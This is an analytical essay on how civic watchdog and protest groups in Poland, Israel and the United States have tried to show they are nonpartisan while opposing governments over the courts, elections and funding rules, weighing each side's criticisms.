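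The groups changed as well, running fewer projects to improve the courts as they turned to defending them. INPRIS, the legal think tank that Bojarski led, called its dilemma "Expert v. Freedom Fighter." A think tank can study how many assistants a judge needs, but when a government proposed to dismiss the whole Supreme Court overnight, its staff understandably felt they had to do more than research. But the groups' criticism of slow and secretive courts had been their best evidence that they did not simply take the judges' side, and they now had less of it to show people who thought the courts needed reform.

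### The case PiS made

PiS presented itself as the party that would reform a judiciary answerable to nobody. Its leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, used the term "legal impossibilism" to describe judges preventing elected politicians from making the changes they were elected to make. PiS said the Constitutional Tribunal had done this to its first government in 2005–2007. The party described judges as a "caste" that looked after its own interests, had never broken properly with communism and had resisted reform for 25 years. It argued that if judges chose most of the Council that nominates new judges, the caste could select its own new members, whereas parliament at least had a mandate from the voters. In this view, groups that defended the old system were protecting a privileged profession, and PiS politicians called them "leftist" and "traitorous."

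Kaczyński knew these circles well, and Bojarski names him as a co-founder of the Helsinki Foundation. Andrzej Rzepliński, who presided over the Tribunal when PiS attacked it, had spent years on the foundation's board. To PiS supporters, the Tribunal and its defenders could easily have looked like one group of friends.

Bojarski himself gives some evidence for PiS's complaint. He describes the judiciary as closed and oversensitive to criticism, and says that some Supreme Court judges had been paid for passing otherwise unavailable rulings to commercial publishers. The claim about communism is weaker, because fewer than 8 percent of the judges serving in 2021 had been in service before 1989.

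PiS's supporters also argued that judges who protest against a government cannot judge it impartially. In 2021 more than 4,000 of Poland's roughly 10,000 judges signed a letter calling on the government and the Supreme Court's president to carry out the rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. A PiS official whose case came before one of them might well feel uneasy. So might a neo-judge, since Akcja Demokracja had put up billboards naming the judges who applied to join the new Council, and opponents refused to shake hands with colleagues they thought had sold out. Polish judges also referred questions about the reforms to the Court of Justice, and Bojarski says that lawyers from the groups put enormous effort into almost every such case, much of it out of public view for tactical reasons. He sees this as good legal work, but someone on the other side could see it as judges and activists preparing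 cases together in secret.

The judges had a good answer to part of this criticism. They were defending a condition of fair trials for everyone, including PiS voters. In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights held, in a case brought by the judge Waldemar Żurek, that a judge's right to speak about the justice system can become a duty when the rule of law is under threat. That covers open letters about the courts but not shunning colleagues, and a litigant may still distrust a judge who has campaigned against the party he supports. The usual remedy is to have another judge hear the case, but PiS instead gave politicians control over appointments. Only 18 judges applied for seats on the new Council, and experts and journalists linked almost all of them to the justice minister.

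PiS's side also campaigned, using public money. The government-created Polish National Foundation spent millions of zlotys on publicity against judges under the slogan "Fair Courts." Prosecutors have since charged two former executives of the public relations firm Solvere with causing the foundation very large losses through the campaign, according to Gazeta.pl's *Kampania "Sprawiedliwe Sądy". Prokuratura*. Both deny the charges.

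### The same standard for Tusk?

Less than two weeks after taking office, Tusk's government used company law to replace the boards of the public broadcasters and shut down a news channel that had served as PiS propaganda. On 22 December 2023 the Helsinki Foundation publicly expressed concern about the legality of these changes. A registry court then refused to recognize the new boards. The culture minister put the companies into liquidation instead, and the courts eventually accepted this.

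The foundation was objecting on behalf of media that had been hostile to groups like itself, while many of its own supporters were celebrating. Unlike the foundation's little-noticed 2015 opinion, this objection gave PiS voters evidence they could check for themselves that the group held both sides to the same standard.

In January 2024 the government removed Dariusz Barski, the national prosecutor. The law required the president's consent to dismiss him, but the government argued that he had never validly held the post because PiS had wrongly brought him back from retirement. Independent lawyers doubted this reasoning too. In April Marcin Szwed, a constitutional lawyer who has worked for the Helsinki Foundation, argued that reform should rest on "legalism, legal certainty, and building citizens' trust in public institutions."

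Other opponents of PiS thought the government was too timid. The more radical activists from KOD and from #SilniRazem ("Strong Together"), a loose online movement, demanded that PiS politicians face legal retribution, and #SilniRazem supporters would accept methods of disputed legality. The judges' associations that had fought hardest against PiS clashed with Adam Bodnar, the new justice minister, over the neo-judges. Bodnar had first offered Duda a compromise on the National Council that would have left them in place. In June 2024 the head of one association said "We are stuck in the shallows" when summing up Bodnar's first six months.

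That criticism of Tusk's government would not have impressed a PiS supporter, because the association was still making the demands it had made under PiS. Its members could fairly reply that European courts had found the appointments defective and that a change of government did not fix them. Not all judges agreed. Jakub Jaraczewski, a legal expert at Democracy Reporting International, explained in Notes from Poland in March 2025 that some older judges saw the neo-judges as traitors to the profession, while other judges argued that most neo-judges would have won promotion on merit anyway.

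A better test of the associations' nonpartisanship is what they say when a government they prefer ignores a court, as Tusk's has. It stopped publishing the Constitutional Tribunal's judgments, which keeps them from taking effect, including one that would have raised the pensions of about 200,000 people. It also refused to accept a decision by a Supreme Court chamber of neo-judges that restored PiS's public funding, although it had accepted the same chamber's confirmation of its own election victory. In September 2024 Tusk told a meeting of judges and constitutional scholars that restoring the legal order might require acts "inconsistent with the letter of the law."

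The groups face a similar problem with court presidents. Under PiS they objected that the justice minister could put people he liked in charge of the courts. Ministers under Tusk have replaced many of those people. Anyone who objected to the minister's power should still object, even if the new presidents are better.

The groups were firmer on asylum. Tusk kept PiS's hard line at the border, and in October 2024 he announced that Poland would temporarily suspend the right to claim asylum. Dozens of organizations, including Amnesty International, protested in an open letter. Such groups had made the same criticism of the PiS government, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee was similarly consistent when it criticized Magyar.

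### From advocacy to ministry

Bodnar had been a senior figure at the Helsinki Foundation and then Poland's ombudsman from 2015 to 2021, for most of PiS's time in power. Maria Ejchart, one of the four founders of Free Courts, became his deputy at the justice ministry. Another founder, Michał Wawrykiewicz, won a seat in the European Parliament in 2024 on the list of Tusk's Civic Coalition (KO). In July 2025 Tusk replaced Bodnar with Żurek, the judge who had won the case in Strasbourg and one of the best-known figures in the resistance to PiS.

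There was good reason to appoint them, since few people understood the damage to the courts as well. Bodnar in particular did not govern as a partisan of the judges' associations, and he disappointed them by seeking a deal with Duda. But PiS could now say that the defenders of the courts had been an opposition waiting to take office.

When the colleagues who stayed at Free Courts assess the ministry's work, they are now judging decisions that one of the group's founders helped make, and such appointments could create the same problem in Hungary. In Poland, the Helsinki Foundation faced it almost at once. It issued its statement on the public media nine days after Bodnar joined the cabinet. The statement was about another minister's decision, but it showed that the foundation would criticize a government in which a former colleague served.

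### Distrust of the policy and distrust of the groups

A poll that Notes from Poland reported in January 2025 found that 35 percent of Poles thought the rule of law had got worse under Tusk, 24 percent thought it had improved, and 28 percent saw no change. These results don't show what Poles think of the watchdog groups. Some people probably answered "worse" because they thought Tusk was breaking the law, and others because he had failed to undo what PiS had done, and people in either group could agree with the Helsinki Foundation. Separate Polish polls measure trust in civil groups.

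Bill and Stanley's survey of April 2024 helps to show what the foundation risked by speaking out. Among strong supporters of KO, 56.3 percent would let a government dismiss the heads of public media if its predecessor had done the same. When the question mentioned that many legal scholars had criticized KO's own purge, 50.6 percent still did not oppose it. A group that depends on such people for donations will probably get little credit from them for repeating the scholars' objection.

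### The Facebook advertisements

The most damaging accusation since the 2023 change of government was about a group's own conduct. On 14 May 2025, four days before the first round of the presidential election, the state research institute NASK warned of political advertisements on Facebook that might have been paid for from abroad, which Polish law forbids. Notes from Poland's *Poland identifies foreign-funded political Facebook ads ahead of presidential election* (2025) reports that politicians from both sides at first suspected Russia. The advertisements were street interviews in which people praised Rafał Trzaskowski, the candidate of Tusk's camp, or criticized his right-wing rivals Karol Nawrocki and Sławomir Mentzen. The two anonymous pages that ran them had spent more in a month than any candidate's official committee had spent on political advertising.

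The next day the news site Wirtualna Polska reported that people from Akcja Demokracja, Iustitia's partner in July 2017, had helped make the videos. According to Notes from Poland's *Polish NGO implicated in alleged illegal election ads favouring frontrunner Trzaskowski* (2025), the group admitted that one of its employees had helped find people willing to appear, as a favor to Estratos Digital, a Vienna company that provided its IT services. Akcja Demokracja said that it understood the videos to be about voter turnout, and that it had neither paid for nor coordinated them. Estratos specializes in digital campaigning for progressive causes, and its majority shareholder is an American fund with ties to the Democratic Party. In written answers, Estratos Digital (2025) said that it ran its Polish campaigns for paying clients with proper contracts.

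Nawrocki's campaign called it "the biggest election scandal." In its own advertisement, quoted in 300Polityka's *Nie pozwól sobie ukraść wyborów* (2025), the campaign accused Akcja Demokracja of running an illegal campaign for "Donald Tusk's stand-in" and correctly noted that the group's head, Jakub Kocjan, had recently worked as an assistant to a KO member of parliament. Trzaskowski had also given Kocjan an award in 2020 for defending judicial independence, and a week before the story broke Kocjan had attended a NASK event on protecting elections from disinformation.

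Other parts of the accusation remain unproven. Trzaskowski denied any involvement, according to Polskie Radio's *Trzaskowski denies link to controversial Facebook ads ahead of Polish vote* (2025). Facebook's owner, Meta, said that the pages' administrator was in Poland and that it had found no evidence of foreign interference, though the administrator's location does not show where the money came from. Prosecutors opened an investigation on 9 June 2025, after Nawrocki won. A deputy justice minister, Myrcha (2026), told parliament that it concerned at least 400,000 zlotys of possibly criminal origin. A year after it began, prosecutors had questioned Trzaskowski as a witness and asked several countries for help, but charged no one. They extended the investigation to 9 December 2026, according to Niezalezna.pl's *Prokuratura przesłuchała Trzaskowskiego i członków jego sztabu. Końca śledztwa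 nie widać* (2026), an article openly hostile to Akcja Demokracja. PiS supporters have as much reason to wonder about an investigation under Tusk's justice minister as KOD's supporters had about Kijowski's prosecution under PiS.

Akcja Demokracja's standing with PiS voters does not depend on the outcome of the investigation. Even by its own account, the group had organized protests against PiS for years and then helped a foreign company find people for videos during an election campaign, and the videos turned out to favor one candidate. In June 2026 Do Rzeczy's *"Ostentacyjnie obrzydliwi". Ogromna kwota z publicznych pieniędzy dla Akcji Demokracji Kocjana* reported that the group had received more than 400,000 zlotys of public money, separate from the sum under investigation. PiS's critics had complained for years about its grants to friendly organizations, and the right-wing press could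 now make the same complaint about Tusk.

The journalists who exposed the affair did better. OKO.press, an investigative site known for its tough coverage of PiS, had been tracking the advertisements before the scandal broke. Three days before the vote, it reported possible American links to a campaign that favored Trzaskowski.

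## Israel: a protest movement under the national flag, and its leaders' entry into party politics

On 4 January 2023, six days after Netanyahu's new coalition took office, his justice minister, Yariv Levin, announced a plan to curb the courts. It would have given the coalition control over judicial appointments and let a bare majority of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, override Supreme Court rulings against its laws. It would also have stopped courts from overturning government decisions as "unreasonable" and freed ministers from the binding advice of government lawyers. Large crowds protested against the plan every week until war began in October.

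The plan's supporters had a serious argument. Israel has no complete written constitution, and in the 1990s the Supreme Court began to strike down laws based on its own reading of a few "Basic Laws." Supreme Court justices held three of the nine seats on the committee that chose judges. Since 2008 a new justice had needed seven votes, so those three could together block any candidate for the court. The right had won most elections since 1977, but the court had still stopped policies that right-wing voters had backed. Those voters saw the protesters as defending the one branch of government that the protesters' side had not lost.

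### The Protest Headquarters

Three founders of the Protest Headquarters, which coordinated the movement, explained their choices at Stanford University in May 2026. They were Yossi Kucik, a former director-general of the prime minister's office; Orni Petruschka, a fighter pilot turned technology entrepreneur; and Dina Zilber, a former deputy attorney general. CDDRL, the Stanford center that hosted them, published a friendly summary, *Inside Israel's Protest Headquarters* (2026).

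Kucik said they decided early to be "enablers" and not leaders. About two hundred protest groups each had their own methods and politics, and no one person could have run them all. Having no single leader protected the movement from the kind of damage KOD suffered in Poland over its founder's invoices. It also meant that nobody could promise the movement as a whole would stay out of party politics.

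The Headquarters took the Israeli flag and national anthem as its symbols. The flag helped protesters answer accusations of disloyalty, but it was less useful against the charge of partisanship, since someone can love the country and still want Netanyahu gone. The Headquarters also called the plan a "judicial coup," a name that no supporter of the government could accept. Zilber described the crisis as a shift "from policy conflict to regime conflict" and said the plan went well beyond a normal reform.

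The movement's best claim to being nonpartisan was its stated aim, which was to stop specific measures, not to topple the government. In principle, the government could end the protests by dropping those measures. The movement also committed itself to nonviolence. A network of 150 legal academics volunteered to write plain-language explanations of each bill as it appeared, which voters who distrusted the protesters could at least check against the bill itself.

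The movement's greatest success began in March 2023, when the defense minister, Yoav Gallant of Netanyahu's own Likud party, called for a halt to the legislation because the conflict was harming the army. Gallant was speaking against his own political interest, and Netanyahu announced his dismissal the next day. About a million people, by Kucik's estimate, filled the streets that night, and the unions called a general strike. Netanyahu suspended the legislation and later kept Gallant in his post.

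Kucik now worries that the movement lost momentum by refusing to call for the government's fall. He may be right, because the government resumed its legislation in the summer and in July passed a law ending judicial review for reasonableness. But a campaign to bring down the coalition would have asked Gallant and others in Likud with doubts to give up power as well as a bill, and that probably would not have led more of them to speak out.

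### Older organizations and a minister named Deri

The Headquarters was new and had no record under other governments, whereas the Movement for Quality Government has sued Israeli governments since 1990. Its *Who We Are?* describes it as non-partisan, lists its campaigns against corruption and its petitions to the Supreme Court, and puts the public money it has recovered at over 4.5 billion shekels. But the only governments and politicians named there are from the Netanyahu years, and a Likud voter reading it would find little reason to think the movement had ever challenged the left.

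The best example of the Movement challenging both left- and right-wing governments is its petitions against Aryeh Deri. In 1993 it asked the Supreme Court to make Yitzhak Rabin, the Labor prime minister, dismiss Deri as interior minister because he was facing corruption charges. The court agreed, and Deri's ultra-Orthodox party, Shas, left the coalition. Rabin lost his majority in the same month that he signed the Oslo accords with the Palestinians. Thirty years later the Movement petitioned against Deri's return as a minister under Netanyahu, since he had by then been convicted more than once, and the court disqualified him again.

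This is stronger evidence of even-handedness than the Polish Helsinki Foundation's 2015 opinion, because the Movement won and its victory badly hurt a left-wing government. A Shas voter could still object that the same religious politician lost his job both times, and few Israelis under forty will remember 1993 unless the Movement reminds them.

The Movement was less careful about keeping its roles separate in 2023. It organized some of the protests and was also the lead petitioner against the reasonableness law, which the Supreme Court struck down on 1 January 2024 by eight votes to seven. The court had never before annulled part of a Basic Law. Supporters of the government saw an unelected group ask unelected judges to protect the judges' own powers, and saw the judges agree. The Movement could reply that no other body was able to rule on the question, but perhaps a group that wasn't also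 leading marches should have brought the case.

The Israel Democracy Institute, a research body founded in 1991, works mostly through surveys, draft laws and expert opinions. It openly opposed the plan but addresses legislators of every party, including those who wrote it. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel, founded in 1972, takes on less popular clients. It has opposed detention without trial for Jewish extremists as well as for Palestinians, which is good evidence of consistency, though most of its cases on the occupation are against the state on behalf of Palestinians. JNS's *New bill aims to cancel all government cooperation with New Israel Fund* describes it as "active in defending terrorists and their families in court." The article also criticizes representatives of the army and the justice ministry for attending one of the Association's seminars, so some officials evidently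 found it worth listening to even though much of the right did not.

### The reservists who threatened not to serve

Brothers in Arms, an organization of military reservists, joined the protests early in 2023. Opponents could not easily dismiss its members as unpatriotic. In July, days before the vote on the reasonableness law, it announced that about 10,000 reservists would stop volunteering for duty if the law passed. Air force pilots made a similar threat in a separate letter. Many of the pilots flew far more often than reservists were legally required to, so they were threatening to withdraw voluntary service, not to disobey orders.

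The government's supporters saw this as close to blackmail. The state had trained these people and given them weapons and aircraft to defend everyone, and they were now using their importance to influence a vote in parliament. In 2005, right-wing rabbis had urged soldiers to refuse to evacuate settlers from Gaza, and many centrist and left-wing Israelis had called that a danger to democracy. Although withholding voluntary service is different from refusing an order, anyone who had condemned the 2005 refusals needed to explain why soldiers should now be able to pressure an elected government, and settlers would not accept that defending democracy justified it.

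When Hamas attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, Brothers in Arms told its members to report for duty at once. Within days it had turned its protest organization into a relief operation that moved families out of the border area, found them supplies and sent equipment to soldiers, while the government was slow to act. Other protest groups did the same. This response helped people regardless of how they voted, and it refuted the fear that the reservists would not fight for a government they opposed. But it could not show Likud voters whether the same reservists would have threatened to stop serving under a left-wing government that weakened the courts.

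Some politicians blamed the protests for the attack. According to the British newspaper The JC, members of Likud suggested that the instability had encouraged Hamas, and one, Tally Gotliv, suggested that the protest leaders had links to Hamas, for which Netanyahu publicly rebuked her. There is no good evidence for Gotliv's claim. The claim that instability encouraged Hamas has some basis, because military intelligence had warned Netanyahu in 2023 that Israel's enemies saw its internal conflict as a weakness. But the government's plan was part of that conflict, as were the protests against it.

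### Outside money and the people left out

Critics on the right said that the movement was the old campaign against Netanyahu under a new name. In 2020 and 2021, protesters had gathered every week outside his official residence to demand that he resign over his corruption trial. Shikma Bressler, a physicist who helped lead those protests, became one of the best-known figures in the 2023 protests. The 2023 crowds also came mainly from the center and left. This doesn't prove that the protesters were insincere about the courts, but Likud voters had seen some of the same people demand Netanyahu's resignation before Levin announced his plan.

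The critics also pointed to foreign money. In March 2025 Jim Jordan and Brian Mast, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, wrote to six organizations to ask whether American government grants had paid for the protests. Four were American foundations and funds, and two were Israeli: the Movement for Quality Government and Blue and White Future, a non-profit that Petruschka co-founded and that raised money for the Headquarters. The Movement had received a small State Department grant. In 2023 the department said that the grant had started under the first Trump administration and supported civics teaching in Jerusalem schools, and that the last payment came in September 2022, before Netanyahu's coalition took office.

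Petruschka said at Stanford that the Headquarters' money came in roughly equal thirds from crowdfunding, Israeli philanthropists and the Jewish diaspora. If so, a substantial part came from abroad, though from private donors who feel a connection to Israel, not from foreign governments. The Kohelet Policy Forum, the Jerusalem think tank that helped shape the judicial plan, also relied heavily on wealthy American donors. Israelis therefore can't judge which of the two campaigns was partisan by whether it took private money from abroad.

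The left objected to whom the broad front left out. Small groups at the protests carried Palestinian flags and argued that a state could not be democratic while it ruled millions of Palestinians who could not vote in its elections. Many organizers wanted to keep these groups at a distance because they feared losing the center and the moderate right. In August 2023, "The Elephant in the Room," a petition signed by well over a thousand academics, directly linked the attack on the courts to the occupation. Few Arab citizens of Israel joined the marches. The national anthem speaks of the yearning of a "Jewish soul," and the Supreme Court that the marchers were defending had approved much of what the army did in the West Bank.

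The organizers chose the symbols most likely to reassure Likud voters, but these were also the least likely to attract Arab citizens, who had as much reason as anyone to want independent courts. The choice also weakened the movement's claim to defend democracy for everyone. But if the Headquarters had centered its campaign on the occupation, it would have had to ask people who disagreed about it to march together anyway, and its reservists and right-wing supporters might well have stayed home.

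### The tax on money from foreign states

The government's main legislative attack on civil groups fell mostly on organizations other than the Headquarters. Israel already had foreign-funding laws from 2011 and 2016. Adalah, a legal center for Israel's Arab minority that opposes such laws, notes in its briefing *The Proposed NGO Taxation Law* that both began as harsher bills and that legislators softened them after protests at home and abroad. A bill from early 2023, described in the Institute for Law and Philanthropy's *Democracy in Crisis* (2023), proposed a 65 percent tax on money from foreign states.

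The next version, from the Likud legislator Ariel Kallner, raised the tax to 80 percent. It would also have barred courts from hearing cases from groups that got most of their money from foreign states, unless those groups also received Israeli state funding. The finance minister could grant exemptions. In February 2025 the bill passed a preliminary vote by 47 to 19. Mistaclim's *Only 19 Members of the Knesset From the Opposition Voted Against*, published by campaigners against the occupation, blames the opposition for the low number of votes against the bill. Parties whose voters had marched for democracy throughout 2023 mostly didn't turn up to defend groups that work for Palestinians, which lends some support to the left's complaint.

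In July 2025 the committee handling the bill discussed a new version with a lower tax and a wider reach. A group could avoid the tax by promising to stay out of political advocacy. Kallner said that European governments had given Israeli organizations more than 1.3 billion shekels in 13 years. The committee's chairman, Simcha Rothman, argued that in a democracy citizens should lead the debate, and that people with unpopular views should not get "a megaphone funded by foreign governments." Gilad Kariv, an opposition legislator, answered that aides to Netanyahu were under criminal investigation over alleged business ties with Qatar, as The Jerusalem Post reported. Rothman's argument has some force, because a foreign government has its own interests and Israelis can't vote it out. But the bill, like the 2016 law, left out foreign private donors, who can also have their own interests.

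The size of the problem was also in doubt. The registrar of associations told the committee that roughly 180 to 200 associations had declared money from foreign states between 2021 and 2023, and that only 20 to 40 depended mainly on it. Im Tirtzu, a right-wing organization, had alleged 500 breaches of the reporting rules. According to Adalah, the registrar said she had no data to support that figure. Her office had opened checks on 200 groups and had found five violations, with about half of the checks well advanced.

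The latest detailed text, the Knesset's *הצעת חוק העמותות* (2025) ("Associations Bill"), dates from 9 December 2025. A group that received more than 100,000 shekels from foreign states would have to promise that for three years it would not organize or pay for protests for or against the actions of elected officials, regularly lobby legislators about bills, or campaign in elections. Without the promise, it would pay the ordinary company tax of 23 percent on the foreign money, and if it broke the promise, it would pay 46 percent. Many of these groups would also have to pay 50,000 shekels to bring a case to the High Court. Organizations that mainly help Holocaust survivors would be exempt.

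The ban on electioneering resembles the American rule for charities. The ban on protest goes much further, because it treats criticism of a minister's actions as support for the minister's rivals. A watchdog group would have to give up its watchdog work to show that it was nonpartisan. The Israel Democracy Institute's *הצעת חוק העמותות* (2025), a legal opinion sent to Rothman on a slightly earlier draft, also objects that almost any group with foreign-state money would face a nearly impossible choice. The tax rate itself may have mattered little, since EU SEE's *Attempts to restrict the funding sources of civil society organizations* (2025) reports that supporters and opponents alike expected the bill to stop such donations altogether.

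The bill seems to have gone no further than the committee. The Knesset rushed through several laws before it dissolved in July 2026, but this bill was not among the four major ones listed in The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset legislative blitz*. Under Israeli rules, a bill that has not passed its first reading lapses when that Knesset ends, and its supporters have to start again.

### From the streets to the Democrats' list

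In January 2026 Moshe Radman and Ami Dror, two of the most prominent protest leaders, joined the Democrats, a left-wing party led by Yair Golan, a former deputy head of the army. Radman had founded the High-Tech Protest. Dror was a former bodyguard of Netanyahu, and police had questioned him in 2024 on suspicion of incitement against the prime minister. Golan welcomed them by saying the protest was "not our guest" but part of the party's "backbone," according to Ynetnews' *Key protest leaders join Democrats party in shift from streets to politics*.

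This sentence hurt the Headquarters' reputation, because a party leader was now claiming a movement whose founders had spent 2023 telling Israelis that it belonged to no party. The JC wrote that the activists were "formalising a long-term political affiliation," and many Likud voters had seen them that way from the start. Radman called the choice facing Israel one "between good and evil." A candidate can talk that way, but it will be harder for the people who marched behind him to persuade Likud voters that they were only arguing about the courts.

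At Stanford, Zilber gave the best argument for such moves. Voters choose parties, not protests, she said, so a movement has to turn its energy into political power and have a plan for the day after it wins. She thought Poland's opposition had lacked such a plan. Protest leaders also have the same right as anyone else to run for office. And because two hundred groups had made up the movement, a few leaders could not formally commit it to a party. Petruschka, however, said that the movement had "folded into" the election campaign, so its own founders no longer drew a clear line between the two.

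The party's primary put Omri Ronen of Brothers in Arms seventh and Radman ninth on a list from which the party thought ten to twelve candidates could realistically win seats, according to Ynetnews' *Israel election 2026*. Golan then described his party as representing protesters, reservists and the civilians who had mobilized after 7 October, making relief work that volunteers had done for everyone part of the party's appeal to voters.

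Tomer Avital, a less famous recruit, matters more for watchdog groups. He is a journalist who had founded Shakuf, an outlet that investigates politicians, and Lobby 99, a civic initiative. He came fifteenth, too low to expect a seat, but his former colleagues will still have to show that they investigate the Democrats as readily as Likud. Poland's Free Courts has a similar problem, but its founders took office after PiS had lost, while the Israeli activists joined a party before the election and asked people to vote for it.

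### A repeal that needed Arab votes

In the election of 27 October 2026, Netanyahu's bloc won 53 of the 120 seats, Eisenkot's bloc 48 and the Arab parties 19. Eisenkot's bloc needed the Arab parties' support to pass anything that Netanyahu's bloc opposed. One of the first targets of Eisenkot's bloc was a March 2025 law that had revived part of Levin's plan by giving politicians, and people they chose, decisive weight in selecting Supreme Court justices.

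The repeal passed a preliminary vote on 18 November. The Jerusalem Post's *Bill to repeal Judicial Selection Committee changes passes first reading* reports that it passed its first reading on 30 November by 60 votes to 4, with most of Netanyahu's bloc not voting. It needs two more readings. Its sponsors included Efrat Rayten of the Democrats, who had campaigned in the primary as an ally of Ronen, and Ahmad Tibi of the Joint List, an Arab party. The movement had kept some distance from the politics of Arab citizens to keep centrist support, but its main demand now depended on Arab legislators. Netanyahu accused Eisenkot of giving in to them.

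The repeal would bring lawyers from the Bar Association back onto the selection committee, which Levin called "corruption," according to Amir Ettinger's *צעד ראשון בדרך לגניזת המהפכה?* (2026) ("A First Step Toward Shelving the Revolution?"). In 2023 the protesters complained that a narrow majority was rushing through a change to the rules of the game, yet the repeal went from its preliminary vote to its first reading in twelve days, before the country had a new government. Its supporters can reasonably answer that they are restoring an arrangement that lasted more than seventy years. It would still be a good sign if the Movement for Quality Government or the Israel Democracy Institute asked them to slow down.

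Eisenkot may not govern for long. After talks on broad unity failed, he announced a minority government on 6 December, and it has a week to win parliament's approval. The Democrats had briefly walked out of the talks in November because he was also negotiating with Likud. Al-Monitor's *Israel's Eisenkot says he can unseat Netanyahu after down-to-wire talks* (2026) describes his partners as "united by little more than antipathy to Netanyahu."

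The Jerusalem Post reported on 1 December that Netanyahu had called for a mass protest outside the Knesset against the government Eisenkot is trying to form. If police under a new minister treat those demonstrators as roughly as they sometimes treated the crowds of 2023, the Association for Civil Rights and the veterans of the Headquarters will have an unusually clear opportunity to defend people who strongly dislike them.

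## United States: legal neutrality and partisan reputation

American law restricts charities much less than Israel's associations bill, which would have taxed groups that refused to give up protest. Under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, a charity must stay out of election campaigns, and in return its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. A charity can sue the president repeatedly and still be legally nonpartisan, so its critics give the legal label little weight.

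### What the tax law forbids

According to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, a charity may never support or oppose a candidate for public office, even indirectly, and one that does can lose its tax exemption. It may publish voter guides and urge people to vote if it favors no candidate. The Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3)s and Campaign Activity* warns that the line between legal and illegal activity is sometimes hard to find because each case depends on its facts. A turnout drive in a heavily Democratic city, for example, can help Democrats even if no volunteer mentions a candidate.

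Unlike a charity, a section 501(c)(4) organization can endorse candidates and pay for campaign advertisements, as long as this is not its main activity. Its donors get no tax deduction. It also owes tax on some political spending and must report its political activities to the IRS, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. Many charities therefore have an electoral arm, a legally separate 501(c)(4) affiliate that can support or oppose candidates. The charity cannot pay for the affiliate's campaigning, but the two can share a name, an office and staff if each covers its own costs.

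### States United and its electoral arm

The States United Democracy Center is a charity that helps state officials protect elections. Its founders include Norm Eisen, who was Barack Obama's ethics counsel and later worked for House Democrats on Trump's first impeachment, and Christine Todd Whitman, a former Republican governor of New Jersey. Its electoral arm, States United Action, keeps a public list of "Election Deniers," a label it applies mainly to politicians who falsely claim that Trump won in 2020 or who tried to overturn his defeat.

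Three days after the November 2026 midterms, the charity published a newsletter, States United's *Democracy Won* (2026), which opened by saying that every American should celebrate, whether their candidates had won or lost. Further down, under the heading "Major losses for Election Deniers," it reported States United Action's count that Election Deniers would hold at least 41 fewer offices in 2027. They had so far lost 70 percent of their races for governor and 83 percent of those for secretary of state, the official who runs elections in most states, according to the same count.

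This was probably lawful, since the voting was over and the charity was reporting results. But nearly everyone on the list is a Republican, so a Republican reader would see an organization congratulate all Americans and then celebrate Republican defeats in the same newsletter. Ordinary readers have no reason to distinguish the charity from the legally separate affiliate that did the counting.

The choice of rule is also open to question. A list built around 2020 leaves out some House Democrats who objected to counting electoral votes for Republican presidents in 2001, 2005 and 2017, and Stacey Abrams, who refused to concede the Georgia governor's race in 2018. States United could fairly answer that none of them came close to what Trump attempted, and that people who reject election results should not be running elections. Republicans might find the list more convincing if it went back to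 2000 and included Democrats who met the same criteria.

### Protect Democracy's argument and the reply to it

Two lawyers from Obama's White House, Ian Bassin and Justin Florence, helped found Protect Democracy after Trump first won the presidency. Its paper *Protecting Democracy Is Not Partisan* admits that the group's tax status does not adequately describe its values. The group says it opposes authoritarianism whether it comes from the left, as in Venezuela, or from the right, as in Hungary. Its three tests of a democratic party are whether the party accepts defeat, rejects violence, and breaks with its own extremists who do neither. The group says many individual Republicans pass, but a powerful faction of their party fails all three.

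The group therefore calls itself nonpartisan but not always bipartisan. It refuses to look for an offender in one party to match each offender in the other. It says that if a Democrat robs a bank, nobody has to find a Republican robber before taking action.

As evidence of fairness, Protect Democracy says it has challenged officials of both parties in court and represented supporters of Trump and of Biden. It also worked to limit presidential emergency powers under both presidents. This example is the most persuasive because the group applied the same rule to the same power regardless of the president's party. Protect Democracy's *About Us* adds that its staff of more than 100 includes conservatives, moderates and progressives.

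In response, conservative critics point to the founders' careers, the group's liberal donors, and its best-known cases, most of which have been against Trump, his administration or his allies. Franey (2026), in *Trump admin set to target George Soros nonprofit*, calls the group a "left-leaning legal powerhouse." The careers and donors are reasons to look closely at what the group does, but a Democratic lawyer can apply a rule fairly. The number of Republican defendants does not by itself show bias.

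The bank robber comparison is a good answer to people who demand equal numbers, but it works less well when people disagree about what counts as an abuse of power. Many Republicans thought the prosecutions of Trump between his two terms were themselves an abuse of power, and they would judge Protect Democracy by what it said about those prosecutions. Having conservatives on its staff would not necessarily reassure them, since a conservative who has broken with Trump may have little in common with his voters.

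The group also makes it hard to tell its two legal entities apart. It explains that "Protect Democracy" is a joint name for a charity, Protect Democracy Project, and a 501(c)(4), Protect Democracy United, so critics who treat the two as one are following the group's own usage.

### Groups with longer records

The Brennan Center for Justice, at New York University's law school, is named after a liberal Supreme Court justice, and its president, Michael Waldman, was Bill Clinton's chief speechwriter. The center calls itself nonpartisan and states beneath *Voters Demand Change* (Waldman, 2026) that it "cannot support or oppose any candidate for office." Its difficulty with conservatives comes mainly from its program. *Voters Want Action* (Waldman, 2026) proposes 18-year terms for Supreme Court justices and a constitutional amendment to undo *Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling that allowed corporations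 and unions to spend on elections. Waldman writes that such changes have broad support among voters of all parties. Republican politicians mostly oppose them, and a conservative who worries about presidential power may still want justices to serve for life. Defending existing rules and campaigning for new ones are both legitimate, but doing both gives a group's opponents more to disagree with.

The center has also taken positions that were awkward for Democrats. In 2022 Elizabeth Goitein, its specialist on emergency powers, criticized Biden for using them to forgive student debt. Waldman now wants Congress to ban partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favor one party, in Democratic and Republican states alike.

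Common Cause, which had campaigned against gerrymandering for decades, found that position harder to hold in 2025. Texas Republicans redrew their congressional districts mid-decade at Trump's urging, and California Democrats proposed to retaliate with their own map. Common Cause announced that it would not automatically oppose such countermeasures if they met certain conditions, including being temporary and proportionate. There is a good argument for this, because if only one party refrains from gerrymandering, the other gains an advantage. But Common Cause had given up its best evidence that it would fight a Democratic gerrymander as hard as a Republican one.

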